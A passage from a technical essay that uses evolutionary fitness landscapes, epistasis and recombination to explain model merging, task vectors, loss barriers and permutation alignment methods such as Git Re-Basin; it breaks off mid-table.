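On a plateau, where many neighbouring genotypes are equally fit, recombination has a different benefit. *Recombination and mutational robustness in neutral fitness landscapes* (Klug, Park and Krug, 2019) models landscapes on which every genotype is either viable or lethal. Selection alone moved populations slightly away from the lethal genotypes. Recombination greatly strengthened this effect and left populations at genotypes that could tolerate most mutations. This may be the closest parallel to averaging several fine-tunes that perform about equally well, because their average also lies in the middle of the group.

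A merge differs from these simulations because it is usually a single cross, without the many generations of selection that would remove bad offspring, so its result depends mostly on where the parents are on the landscape. Developers can partly make up for the missing selection by trying many mixing coefficients and keeping the best merged model.

### Rugged landscapes that are easy to climb

The highest peaks in a landscape can be easy to reach even when there are many peaks. For *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues edited nine DNA positions in a gene that the bacterium *E. coli* needs to survive the antibiotic trimethoprim. Four possible letters at each position give 262,144 variants, and the team measured the fitness of 99.7% of them. After setting aside most of the nonfunctional variants, they found 514 peaks, of which only 74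 were high.

Papkou and colleagues then simulated a million uphill walks from random starting points, and 76.5% ended on a high peak. The typical high peak was reachable from 69% of the variants in the landscape, whereas the typical low peak was reachable from only 28 variants. The shortest uphill route to a high peak averaged 6.65 steps, compared with 6.06 on a perfectly smooth landscape. They conclude that these results contradict the predictions of classical random models such as NK.

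Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, tested whether the result holds in other landscapes. In six measured landscapes, including this one, the chance of ending on one of the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. In simulated NK landscapes with nine four-state sites, it fell from 100% at K = 0 to 24.8% at K = 8, the most rugged case. This is still higher than the 14% expected if every peak were equally likely to be reached, because higher peaks tend to be reachable from more places.

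Li and Zhang also dispute how rugged the bacterial landscape is. Papkou and colleagues wrote that a completely random landscape would have a similar number of peaks. When Li and Zhang shuffled the fitness values of all the variants, they got an average of 5,913 peaks, more than eleven times the real number. Shuffling only the working variants gave 1,487. By either count, the real landscape is much smoother than a random one, which helps explain why it is easy to climb.

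Peaks that are easy to reach are not necessarily easy to combine. Two bacterial peaks differed at an average of 6.67 of the nine positions, compared with 6.61 for two random variants, so the peaks were not clustered. Kauffman's condition that high peaks lie near one another therefore fails here, even though uphill walks do well. Similarly, training may reliably find good networks that still merge poorly.

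### How far the analogy carries over to networks

In the NK model, each site is in one state or another, so the average of two genotypes does not exist. The model can be extended to cover averages. *Tunably Rugged Landscapes with Known Maximum and Minimum* (Manukyan, Eppstein and Buzas, 2014) describes how to rewrite any NK landscape as a sum of interaction terms, each a product of at most K + 1 sites. This sum also has a value when sites take fractional values. The fitness of the exact midpoint between two genotypes therefore equals the average fitness of their offspring, which is 0.64 for the peaks 100 and 111. A neural network's loss is not a sum of this kind, so the equality is only a loose guide for networks.

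A fixed K is harder to apply to neural networks. Almost every weight in a network affects how almost every other weight influences the loss, so counting these interactions would put K close to N − 1. The NK model would then imply that changing a single weight replaces the loss with an unrelated value, and training by small steps could not work. But Yu and colleagues deleted 90% of the changes made by fine-tuning with little effect on performance. K counts interactions regardless of their strength, and most interactions in a trained network must be weak.

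The random tables are also unrealistic, because neither evolution nor engineering picks landscapes at random. *Non-Generic Properties of Evolved Landscapes* reports that when selection shapes an NK landscape as it grows, the distribution of its peaks differs greatly from that of a random landscape with the same pattern of interactions. Kounios and colleagues found that ruggedness depends on how genes map onto traits. When each of 100 traits had its own gene, none of 1,000 simulated populations reached the best solution. With a highly evolved network of interactions between genes, all 1,000 reached it, even though each set of traits had the same fitness as before. Engineers also choose neural network architectures that train well, so the landscapes they work with are probably smoother than random tables would suggest.

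The peak counts do not apply to neural networks, because they assume a short list of possible states at each site, random fitness values and a search that changes one site at a time. Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, adjusts all the weights together. A search like that might not stop at a genotype that counts as a peak because no single change improves it.

Neural networks have no established estimate of K, and the papers on merging by Ilharco, Yadav, Yu, Goddard and their colleagues do not attempt one. Kauffman and Weinberger estimated K for antibodies, which typically improve through six to eight mutations. The NK model produced walks of that length when K was about 40. A similar fit for a network would need a definition of a step, since weights can change by any amount. The correlation between neighbours would be close to 1 for tiny steps and much lower for large ones,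 so the estimate of K would depend on the step size.

Two qualitative predictions still hold, because they do not depend on the random tables. First, models with a recent common ancestor should merge better than unrelated models, since they differ less and merging them breaks up fewer working combinations. Second, skills should combine well if they depend on separate parts of the network. Two task vectors that change parts with no influence on each other can be added without loss, even if the interactions within each part are strong.

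The T5-Large fine-tunes lost much of their performance when averaged, even though they shared a base, so a shared base is not sufficient for merging to work. The NK model allows for this, because interactions between even a few changes can do substantial harm, but dilution could also explain some of the loss. The two predictions also follow from any other model in which changes interact mainly within limited groups. Merging experiments that confirm them would therefore be evidence of epistasis in networks, but not of the NK model in particular.

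## Why the average of two good solutions can be bad

The same two parents, whether organisms or models, can give a good result when combined one way and a bad one when combined another. Breeders use crossover, which takes each coordinate (a gene or a weight) from one parent or the other. People who merge models average the weights, which takes the midpoint of each coordinate, or add task vectors, which applies both parents' changes in full.

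Suppose a model has two settings, x and y, and its quality is xy. The base is (0, 0), and the parents are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both score 0. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.25, and their sum, (1, 1), scores 1. Crossover gives all four combinations of 0 and 1 in equal shares, with a mean score of 0.25. The average scores higher than both parents even though the synergy is strong, with an epistasis e of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

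Now let the quality be xy + (1 − x)(1 − y), which rewards settings that match. The parents (0, 0) and (1, 1) both score 1, but their average scores 0.5. The parents (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 0 and have the same average, so averaging raises their score to 0.5. On surfaces like these, which contain no squares of x or y, the score at the midpoint of two opposite corners differs from the parents' mean score by e/4, just as the average offspring's does in a cross. Synergy lowers the midpoint's score when one parent has both changes and the other has neither. It raises the score when each parent has one change, as two fine-tunes of the same base do, so the danger for fine-tunes is negative epistasis. In the Dobzhansky-Muller example, the midpoint would score 0.85 instead of 1.

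Averaging is therefore harmful here because the peaks are at opposite corners, but the corner scores alone don't determine whether it will be. A quality of 1 − (x − y)² has the same four corner scores as the matching example and the same e of 2, but its midpoint scores 1 because a ridge joins the two peaks.

In biology, reshuffling two parents' genes can do harm even when averaging their traits does not. A first-generation hybrid has one copy of each gene from each parent, so if gene effects simply add up, its traits are midway between theirs. In Schneemann and colleagues' formula for this case, if both parents are at the optimum, their first-generation hybrid is too. Crossover reshuffles the genes in later generations, which lose fitness in proportion to the total evolutionary change between the parents.

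### Convex sets and convex losses

A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. A disc is convex and a crescent is not. A loss is convex if its value at the midpoint of any two models is never higher than their mean loss:

$$L\!\left(\frac{\theta_A+\theta_B}{2}\right) \le \frac{L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)}{2}$$

For a smooth loss, the same then holds for any number of models and any positive coefficients that sum to 1, a result known as Jensen's inequality. The models with a loss below any chosen level therefore form a convex set, so if two models both meet a standard, their average does too.

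Even when the loss is convex, adding together the changes from two good fine-tunes can produce a bad model. Suppose the loss is (1 − x)², which is convex, and the base model is at x = 0. Two fine-tunes each move x to 1, where the loss is zero. Their average is also at 1, but adding both changes to the base moves x to 2, where the loss is as high as it was at the base. *Diminishing-returns epistasis among random beneficial mutations in a multicellular fungus* describes the same geometry in Fisher's model. Two mutations can each bring an organism equally close to the optimum, but the benefit of having both still varies widely with their directions.

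The loss of an ordinary neural network is not convex in its weights. *Tangent Model Composition for Ensembling and Continual Fine-tuning* (2023) avoids this problem by replacing the network with a linear approximation around its pre-trained weights. The approximation's outputs change in proportion to changes in its weights, so the usual losses are convex. This guarantees that, on any dataset, the averaged model's loss is no higher than the average loss of the models that went into it. The guarantee applies only to models trained in this linearised form.

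Even when the loss is convex between two solutions, the guarantee for their average can be weak. Suppose a mathematics specialist has a loss of 0.1 on mathematics and 3.0 on code, and a code specialist has the reverse. Each has a loss of 1.55 on an equal mix of the two tasks, so convexity guarantees only that the averaged model's loss on that mix is at most 1.55. A model that is poor at both tasks could meet that bound. Porrello, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Second-Order Perspective on Model Compositionality and Incremental Learning* that each fine-tune needs to stay reasonably good at the other fine-tunes' tasks.

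### A network with two weights

A very small network can show how convexity fails. It multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v. If the input is 1 and the correct output is 1, the squared error is

$$L(u,v) = (1-uv)^2$$

Any pair of weights whose product is 1 has zero loss. Two such pairs are (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). Their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), has a product of 1.5625 and a loss of 0.316. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) also have zero loss, but their midpoint, (0, 0), always outputs 0 and has a loss of 1.

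Every perfect pair computes exactly the same function, so averaging fails here because of the shape of the set of perfect solutions, not because the networks have conflicting skills. That set is a curve with two separate branches. The first two solutions lie on the same branch, so a path along the curve connects them without raising the loss. The straight line between them leaves the curve, so the loss rises along it. The second two solutions lie on different branches, and any continuous path between them must pass through a point where u is zero and the loss is exactly 1.

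Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) generalise both cases in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*. For networks that only multiply by square matrices, with as many independent examples as inputs, they prove that the perfect solutions form $2^{l-1}$ separate pieces, where $l$ is the number of layers. They also prove that the loss on the straight line between two perfect solutions can be arbitrarily high, even if both belong to the same piece. In the two-weight network, the perfect pairs (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) have a midpoint with a loss of about 600. The second proof also covers many realistic networks, because it requires only that scaling one layer up and the next down can leave the output unchanged.

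This result shows that the average of two good solutions can be bad, but it is little evidence of how often that happens. The bad examples need very unequal weights, and Zhao and colleagues prove that limiting the size of the weights also limits the barrier between solutions related by such rescaling. They suggest that ordinary training reaches only a small part of the set of solutions. The distance between the solutions also matters a great deal. If two fine-tunes start from (1, 1) and end at (1.1, 0.909) and (0.909, 1.1), both are still essentially perfect, and their midpoint has a loss of only 0.00008 because a short stretch of the curve of solutions is nearly straight.

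### Formulas for small changes

For small changes, the slope and curvature of the loss at the base are enough to predict its value nearby. Let $g$ be the list of slopes, one for each weight. Let $H$, the Hessian, be the table of second derivatives, which give the rate at which the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves. For a small task vector $a$,

$$L(\theta_0+a) \approx L(\theta_0) + g^\top a + \tfrac12 a^\top H a$$

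Here $a^\top H a$ means multiplying each entry of $H$ by the two matching entries of $a$ and adding up the results. To find the epistasis between task vectors $a$ and $b$, put this approximation into the four-way difference from genetics. The base loss and the slopes cancel, and so does the curvature along each vector alone, leaving

$$L(\theta_0+a+b) - L(\theta_0+a) - L(\theta_0+b) + L(\theta_0) \approx a^\top H b$$

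Since this measures loss, a positive value means that the sum is worse than the separate effects predict.

The same approximation gives the effect of averaging. With $d = a - b$, the difference between the two models,

$$\frac{L(\theta_0+a)+L(\theta_0+b)}{2} - L\!\left(\theta_0+\frac{a+b}{2}\right) \approx \tfrac18\, d^\top H d$$

If this is positive, the averaged model has a lower loss than the mean of its parents' losses. If it is negative, the loss has a hump along the straight line between the parents. Porrello and colleagues prove the general version, for any number of models and any positive coefficients that sum to 1, and it is exact within the approximation.

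They then assume that the base model is at a local minimum of the combined loss on all the tasks, which rules out negative curvature and so makes averaging safe. Taken literally, this strong assumption means that no small change to the base, including one made by fine-tuning, could reduce the combined loss. The guarantee only requires that the curvature not be negative in the directions that separate the models.

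In the two-weight network with base (1, 1), every entry of $H$ is 2. Let $a$ be (0.1, 0) and $b$ be (0, 0.1). The first formula predicts an interaction of 0.02, and the true value is 0.024. The second predicts that the loss at the midpoint equals the mean of the two losses. The midpoint's loss is actually 0.0105, and the mean is 0.0100. The formulas are much less accurate over longer distances. For the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with the base at (0, 0), the second formula predicts a hump of 2, but the true hump is 1.

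Short training gives another reason to add task vectors. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a model is fine-tuned with a single step of gradient descent on its whole dataset, its task vector is the negative gradient of the loss times the step size. Adding several such vectors is exactly the same as taking one step of joint training on all the tasks. With more steps, the two results differ by an amount that depends on the second derivatives of the loss and the square of the step size. On seven image tasks, merges of models trained for one pass over the data did about as well as merges of fully trained ones. In practice, people train with many small batches and more complex update rules, so the equivalence is only approximate.

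Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, tested a first-order forecast related to the local formulas on six fine-tunes of CLIP, an image model. They predicted how the outputs of a model fine-tuned on one task would change when they added a fifth of another task vector, then compared the directions of the predicted and actual changes on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The forecast scored 0.95 with slopes measured at the fine-tuned model and 0.12 with slopes measured at the base model.

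If the two fine-tunes did not interact, both sets of slopes would give the same forecast. The gap, which appeared within the first few dozen training steps, is therefore direct evidence that they interact in the outputs. The interaction did little damage at this strength, changing only about 1% of the predicted labels. For complete merges, even the forecast from the fine-tuned model fell to between 0.67 and 0.79, depending on the merging method. Measuring the slopes at two points along the path raised it to at least 0.96. Curvature at the base therefore predicts the effect of a full-strength merge poorly, although the path seems fairly smooth.

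### Non-additive and non-convex are different properties

The two formulas use the same table of second derivatives in different ways, so a loss can have either interactions or humps without the other. In the four invented losses below, the base is (0, 0), the task vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each fine-tuned model has a loss of 1.

| Loss | Convex? | Loss of base | Loss of sum | Interaction | Loss of average |
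|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | Yes | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (u + v)² | Yes | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| (1 − u²)² + (1 − v²)² | No | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.125 |
| (1 − uv)² | No | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5625 |

In the second row, the changes interact badly and their sum is terrible, but averaging does no harm. In the third row, the changes do not interact and their sum is perfect, yet the average is worse than either fine-tune because each weight has to reach 1 to be useful and averaging leaves both at 0.5.

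Mathematicians who study optimisation also distinguish submodularity from convexity. *Gradient Methods for Submodular Maximization* (2017) explains that a smooth function is submodular if none of its second derivatives between different variables is positive. Roughly, this means that changes to different variables have diminishing returns when combined. Convexity also depends on the curvature along each variable separately. *Continuous Submodular Function Maximization* (2020) notes that submodular functions can be convex, concave (convex upside down) or neither.

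Whether two models "interfere" depends on whether one plans to average them or add them. Averaging two identical task vectors changes nothing, because $d$ is zero. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly bases its measure of interference on how much the task vectors disagree, so identical vectors score zero. Adding identical vectors doubles the change, and any curvature along that direction then counts as interaction, since $a^\top H b$ becomes $a^\top H a$.

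### Finding out why a merge failed

A merged model may lose a skill because of dilution, curvature along one task vector, or interaction between two. Averaging two fine-tunes halves each task vector. Dilution is the loss we would expect if half the vector gave half the benefit. Curvature is the departure from that proportion, as in the third row of the table, where half a change gives less than half the benefit. Neither depends on the other model. Interaction is the effect that remains after accounting for what each task vector does separately.

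Running each fine-tune alone at the strength it has in the merge separates these causes. Suppose the tests of mathematics give these invented scores:

| Model | Mathematics score |
|---|---|
| Base | 40 |
| Mathematics fine-tune, full strength | 80 |
| Mathematics fine-tune, half strength | 55 |
| Code fine-tune, half strength | 38 |
| Average of the two fine-tunes | 45 |

The averaged model scores 35 points below the specialist. Half of the specialist's 40-point gain would have given a score of 60, so dilution accounts for 20 points. The half-strength model scored 55, so curvature accounts for another 5. The code fine-tune lowers mathematics by 2 points on its own, as a side effect. Together, these separate effects predict a score of 53, and the remaining 8 points come from interaction. Someone who compared only the averaged model and the specialist might have blamed all 35 points on a conflict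 between mathematics and code.

Dilution and interaction also need different remedies. Raising the coefficients reverses dilution but makes interaction worse, because interaction grows roughly with the product of the two strengths. Raising both from half to full strength would about quadruple it.

Training choices can change how well a skill survives a merge without changing the skill itself. *DisTaC* (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP models fine-tuned on eight image tasks with and without label smoothing, which makes a model less confident in its answers. The separate models were about 90% accurate either way, but merging them by task arithmetic gave 70.4% without smoothing and 51.0% with it. Dilution is a plausible reason, because a model that only slightly prefers the right answer can lose that preference when its task vector shrinks, but we can't distinguish dilution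 from interaction using the merged scores alone.

Yoshida and colleagues also trained one of the eight models with a learning rate ten times higher, which made its task vector five to seven times longer. Accuracy after task arithmetic fell from 70.4% to 63.6%. They argue that the long vector dominates the direction of the sum, so the short ones have little effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the effects simply added up, each short vector would still contribute as much as it does alone. The long vector must also cause side effects, introduce curvature or interactions, or require smaller coefficients. They recommend shrinking the long vector instead of stretching the short ones.

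Zhu, Li and Cai ran a version of this test on language models in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026). They varied the strengths of two task vectors from 0 to 1.2 and recorded the scores the model gave each possible next word. They predicted the scores for both vectors together by adding the effects of each vector on its own. They measured interaction as the error of this prediction, expressed as a percentage of the total change from the base model.

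On code prompts, the measured interaction between a code vector and a random direction of the same length was at most 0.5%. It was 2.5% for code and mathematics, and 8.5% for code and safety training. The highest value, 9.3%, came from adding two fine-tunes for the same task, which Zhu and colleagues had expected to rank near the bottom. They point out that adding similar vectors doubles the movement in one direction, so this figure includes curvature as well as interaction. The results also depended on the prompts, as the gap of about six points between the safety and mathematics pairs disappeared on mathematics prompts.

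Task vectors can interact measurably in a merged model without that interaction causing the merge to fail. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) added six task vectors to a small language model at 1.5 times their normal strength. The merged model averaged 0.42 on coding questions, compared with about 0.91 for the code specialist. Zhu then computed the interaction as the difference between the network's internal activity and the sum of the separate effects, and removed it at every word. The model still scored only between 0.25 and 0.39. In a larger model with three task vectors, reducing their strength from 2 to 1 cut the average loss of coding performance from 30.2% to 10.5%. Zhu concludes that the separate changes were too large in total.

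A merged model's scores can show epistasis even when the internal effects add up perfectly, because their sum can push the model past the point where it gives sensible answers. Similarly, two mutations with additive effects on a protein can interact in their effect on fitness. A test for interaction therefore has to specify whether it measures internal activity or performance.

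## Loss barriers between separately trained networks

To find out whether averaging two networks will work, researchers usually measure the loss at many points on the straight line between their weights. The loss barrier is the height of the worst point on that line above the mean loss of the two ends:

$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{0\le\lambda\le 1} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big) - \frac{L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)}{2}$$

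If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity, where a mode is a low-loss solution that training has found. In the two-weight network, the perfect solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a barrier of 1, so they lack linear mode connectivity.

The formula suits networks with similar losses. If the two networks have losses of 0.2 and 0.6 and the loss rises steadily along the line between them, the formula gives a barrier of 0.2, even though the loss never exceeds that of the worse network. Many papers therefore subtract a weighted mean of the two losses at each point, which makes the barrier zero in this case. Both versions include the ends of the line, so the barrier can't be negative. A barrier of zero may mean that the loss is constant along the line or that the midpoint has a lower loss than either network.

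### Sharing the start of training

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) asked how much training two networks must share before the error stays flat along the line between them. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps and made two copies. Each copy then finished training on the same images, but in a different random order and with different random distortions. The researchers measured the error rate at 30 points on the line between the finished copies, and counted the copies as connected if the rate at every point was less than two percentage points above the copies' mean.

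| Network | Images | Shared training needed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (a large photograph collection) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

The team copied each of the four larger networks before any training, then trained the two copies separately. Both copies ended up working well, but the worst points on the line between their weights did no better than random guessing.

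Copies that separate later also have less time to move apart, which might explain the result by itself. To check, Frankle and colleagues gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run after the split, and the results hardly changed. The percentages do depend on which images are used to measure stability. With the training images instead of new ones, ResNet-50 needed more shared training to become stable, and Inception-v3 was not stable at any split point they tried.

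Early training therefore seems to determine which region of weights a network ends up in, and later randomness within that region does little harm. This fits the NK model's prediction that models with a recent common ancestor should merge better, but for most of these networks the ancestor must also be partly trained. Fine-tunes of one base model share all of its pre-training, which helps explain why model soups work.

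### The order of neurons

Networks that start from different random weights usually have a large barrier between them, partly because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary.

Suppose a network has to output the absolute value of a number, so that 3 and −3 both give 3. It can do this with two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies the input by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The network then adds the two outputs. In network A, the neurons have input weights of 1 and −1, so the first responds to positive numbers and the second to negative ones. Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order, with weights of −1 and 1. The two networks give identical outputs for every input, but averaging their weights gives input weights of 0 and 0, so the averaged network always outputs 0. If we swap the neurons in B before averaging, its weights match those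 of A and the averaged network gives the correct output.

This is an example of reciprocal sign epistasis, in which two changes are each harmful alone but not together. Turning A into B means changing both input weights. On the inputs 1 and −1, changing either weight alone raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, and changing the other then returns it to 0.

In a larger network, moving a neuron means moving all its incoming and outgoing weights together. A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ possible orders, and the possibilities multiply across layers. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) counted about $10^{3498}$ equivalent versions of a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, and about $10^{55109}$ of ResNet-50. Two separate training runs have almost no chance of ending with their neurons in the same order.

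### Competing conventions

Researchers who used artificial evolution to design neural networks met this difficulty decades ago and named it the competing conventions problem. Suppose a network needs three hidden neurons that do jobs A, B and C. One parent has them in the order A, B, C and the other in the order C, B, A. An offspring that takes its first neuron from the first parent and the rest from the second gets A, B, A. It does job A twice and job C not at all, although both parents could do all three. Because of this, some researchers gave up crossover, the combining of two parents, and relied on mutation alone.

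NEAT, a method that Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, deals with the problem by numbering each connection when a mutation adds it to a network. The connection keeps that number in all the network's descendants. When the program crosses two networks, it lines up the connections that have the same number. The offspring takes the weight of a shared connection from either parent, and it takes unshared connections only from the fitter parent.

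These historical markings require a common ancestor. Networks that start from separate random weights have none, so a program has to match their neurons by what they do. Ainsworth and colleagues credit Ashmore and Gashler with first using matching algorithms to do this, in 2015. In 2020, Uriot and Izzo used matching in crossover, pairing the neurons with the most similar activity before mixing the parent networks. Fine-tunes of one base model should rarely need matching, because a neuron's position shows which neuron of the base it came from. Position works like a historical marking as long as fine-tuning has not changed what the neuron does.

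### How Git Re-Basin matches neurons

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that barriers between networks trained in the usual way come almost entirely from differences in neuron order. Informally, they proposed that we can reorder the neurons in most of the solutions that stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches of data) finds so that no barrier remains between any two of these solutions.

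Ainsworth and colleagues tested this by looking for good reorderings. Their fastest method, weight matching, looks for the permutation $\pi$ that brings the weights of B as close as possible to those of A. Because reordering doesn't change the total size of the weights, this is the same as making the sum of the products of matching weights as large as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \theta_A \cdot \pi(\theta_B)$$

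In the two-neuron example, this sum is 0 with B in its original order and 4 after the swap, so the method swaps the neurons. For a deep network, it works as follows:

1. Pick one hidden layer and hold the order of all the others fixed.
2. Score every pairing of a neuron in A with a neuron in B by multiplying their matching incoming and outgoing weights and adding up the products.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, for which fast exact algorithms exist, and reorder that layer of B.
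4. Go on to the other layers, and repeat until no layer changes.

The procedure has to repeat because reordering one layer also rearranges the weights that connect it to its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best order for all layers at once is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The procedure may therefore stop at a pairing that is good but not the best. It runs in seconds to a few minutes and needs no data.

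The second method, activation matching, runs both networks on the training data and pairs the neurons that respond most alike. The third searches for the permutation that gives the midpoint the lowest loss. It worked best, but only by a small margin, and it required far more computation.

All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it between two ResNet-20 networks only when every layer was 32 times the standard width. On ImageNet, matching cut the barrier by 67%.

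They also trained two networks on different parts of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. One network saw 20% of the examples from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50, and the second network saw the remaining examples. After weight matching, the merged network had a lower test loss than either original network, but it was not more accurate. An ensemble of the two did better, as did a single network trained on all the data.

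The first results also depended on layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network separately for each input. Many image networks instead use batch normalisation, which relies on averages collected during training, and those averages are wrong for a merged network. Jordan and colleagues showed in 2022 that recomputing the averages after the merge extends the results to these networks.

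Entezari's conjecture is nearly impossible to refute for networks of realistic size, because there are too many permutations to check and failing to find a good one doesn't prove that none exists. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of good solutions that no permutation can connect, but ordinary training may never reach such solutions. They concluded that connectivity comes from how people train networks and not from the architecture alone.

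*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2024) proves that reordering connects networks with a single hidden layer if the layer is wide enough and the training steps are small enough. For deeper networks, the proof assumes that the weights of different neurons are statistically independent, which may not be true after training.

### Width without permutation

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that very wide, separately trained networks can be averaged with their neurons in the original order. Researchers had assumed that width helps because it gives the matching procedure more permutations to choose from. When layers were 32 times the standard width, averaging two ResNet-20 networks lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 points without weight matching and 5.1 points with it. For VGG-11 networks, the drop was 1.3 points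 without matching and 7.0 with it. The results varied a lot between runs, so the comparison is rough, but matching was clearly not necessary.

Their explanation is that the averaged network behaves like an ensemble. In layer $\ell$ of a very wide network, they found that the output of the average is close to

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{\ell}\big(f_\ell(A)+f_\ell(B)\big)$$

where $f_\ell(A)$ and $f_\ell(B)$ are the outputs of the same layer in the two parents. This happens when the weights of A barely respond to the signals of B, and the reverse. The signals of both parents then pass through the network side by side, and each layer halves them again. In a five-layer network, the final output is 1/32 of the parents' sum.

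This is extreme dilution, with almost no interaction between the parent networks. The shrinking doesn't change which answer gets the highest score, so the network stays accurate. But it makes the network much less confident, which raises the loss. Ito and colleagues had to rescale the final scores before the loss barrier fell close to zero, which shows that lost confidence alone can create a barrier.

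The effect also depends on weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. When Ito and colleagues weakened it, the effect disappeared because the two networks' signals no longer stayed separate. Their experiments covered only small image datasets, and language models are not built 32 times wider than they need to be.

### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, can change their weights in more ways than by reordering neurons and still compute the same function. An attention layer sets how much each word draws on each of the others by multiplying a "query" by a "key". Doubling every query and halving every key leaves the result unchanged. More generally, any invertible matrix applied to the queries can be undone in the keys. The main channel that carries information from layer to layer can also be rotated as a whole, provided that the weights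 every layer uses to read from it and write to it are rotated to match.

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used these extra symmetries to align small transformers trained from separate random weights. They started from weight matching, then adjusted the alignment by gradient descent to reduce the loss around the midpoint. The table shows the remaining barriers for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and for small versions of GPT-2.

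| Alignment | Image classifiers | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with permutations but no rotation | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Each alignment preserves the function that each parent network computes, so learning one is not the same as retraining the networks. It still requires data, and for the image classifiers it took 5 passes over the training images, compared with 150 to train each network.

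Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied a similar method to much larger models that other groups had trained. They adjusted both parents instead of only one, which made a good alignment easier to find. For two Pythia language models with a billion weights each, the barrier on Wikipedia text was 4.60 without alignment and 4.75 after weight matching. The method of Theus and colleagues reduced it to 0.42, and Li and Shen's method reduced it to 0.23.

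These figures are logarithmic. At a barrier of 4.60, the averaged model typically gives the correct next word about a hundredth of the probability that the parent models give it, and at 0.23 it gives about a fifth less than they do. The average of two unaligned models is therefore useless, and even with the best alignment the average is noticeably worse than its parents.

Model size alone does not determine how high the barrier is. Li and Shen found that the barrier stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, which is about the same size. They suggest that the training data, the starting weights or the course of training may explain the difference. They measured the language models' barriers only on Wikipedia text, so skills such as arithmetic or following instructions might survive less well.

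### One permutation for many networks

Most of these experiments align one pair of networks at a time. Averaging three networks requires putting the neurons of all three into a single order that works for every pair. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) call the existence of such an order strong connectivity, as opposed to weak connectivity, where each pair may need its own permutation. They argue that Entezari's formal conjecture implies strong connectivity if reordering a solution always gives another solution of the same kind, but that earlier experiments support only weak connectivity.

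To test the strong version, they trained networks A, B and C separately, aligned A with C and B with C, and measured the barrier between A and B. The barrier shrank as the networks got wider but stayed much higher than when they aligned A with B directly. They conjecture that strong connectivity may hold in very wide networks. The matching methods may also miss better permutations.

A permutation found for one pair of networks can also align other pairs that share their training history. Sharma and colleagues found a permutation for two finished networks, then applied it to saved copies from earlier in the same two training runs. The permutation kept the error barrier between 3 and 8 percentage points at every stage of training, compared with about 70 points between the finished networks without it. This goes beyond what Ainsworth and colleagues found, because weight matching on half-trained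 networks usually fails. The same permutation also aligned other networks that had branched off from the two originals after the first few passes over the data.

These results suggest that two families of fine-tunes from different base models might need only one alignment between them, although Sharma and colleagues tested image classifiers, not fine-tuned language models.

Merging many networks can also fail because of the merging procedure. Git Re-Basin's version for several networks repeatedly aligns one of them with the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average comes from networks that are not yet aligned, so it may be a bad network and a poor target for alignment. Its method merges pairs first, then pairs of the results, and so on, which takes more computation.

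According to Theus and colleagues, *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) found that alignments from weight matching carry over better from one pair of networks to another than alignments learned from the loss do. The learned alignments may fit the pair they were learned on too closely.

### Small gains near the ends

Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, looked for the best point on the line between two networks, whereas the barrier describes only the worst. They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of three widths, grouped them into 50 pairs and aligned each pair by weight matching. Accuracy rose slightly a short way from one network towards its partner, then fell towards the midpoint.

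The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, at a short distance that the researchers chose in advance using the training images. At 16 times the standard width, that distance was a tenth of the way.

| Direction of the move | 4× width | 8× width | 16× width |
|---|---|---|---|
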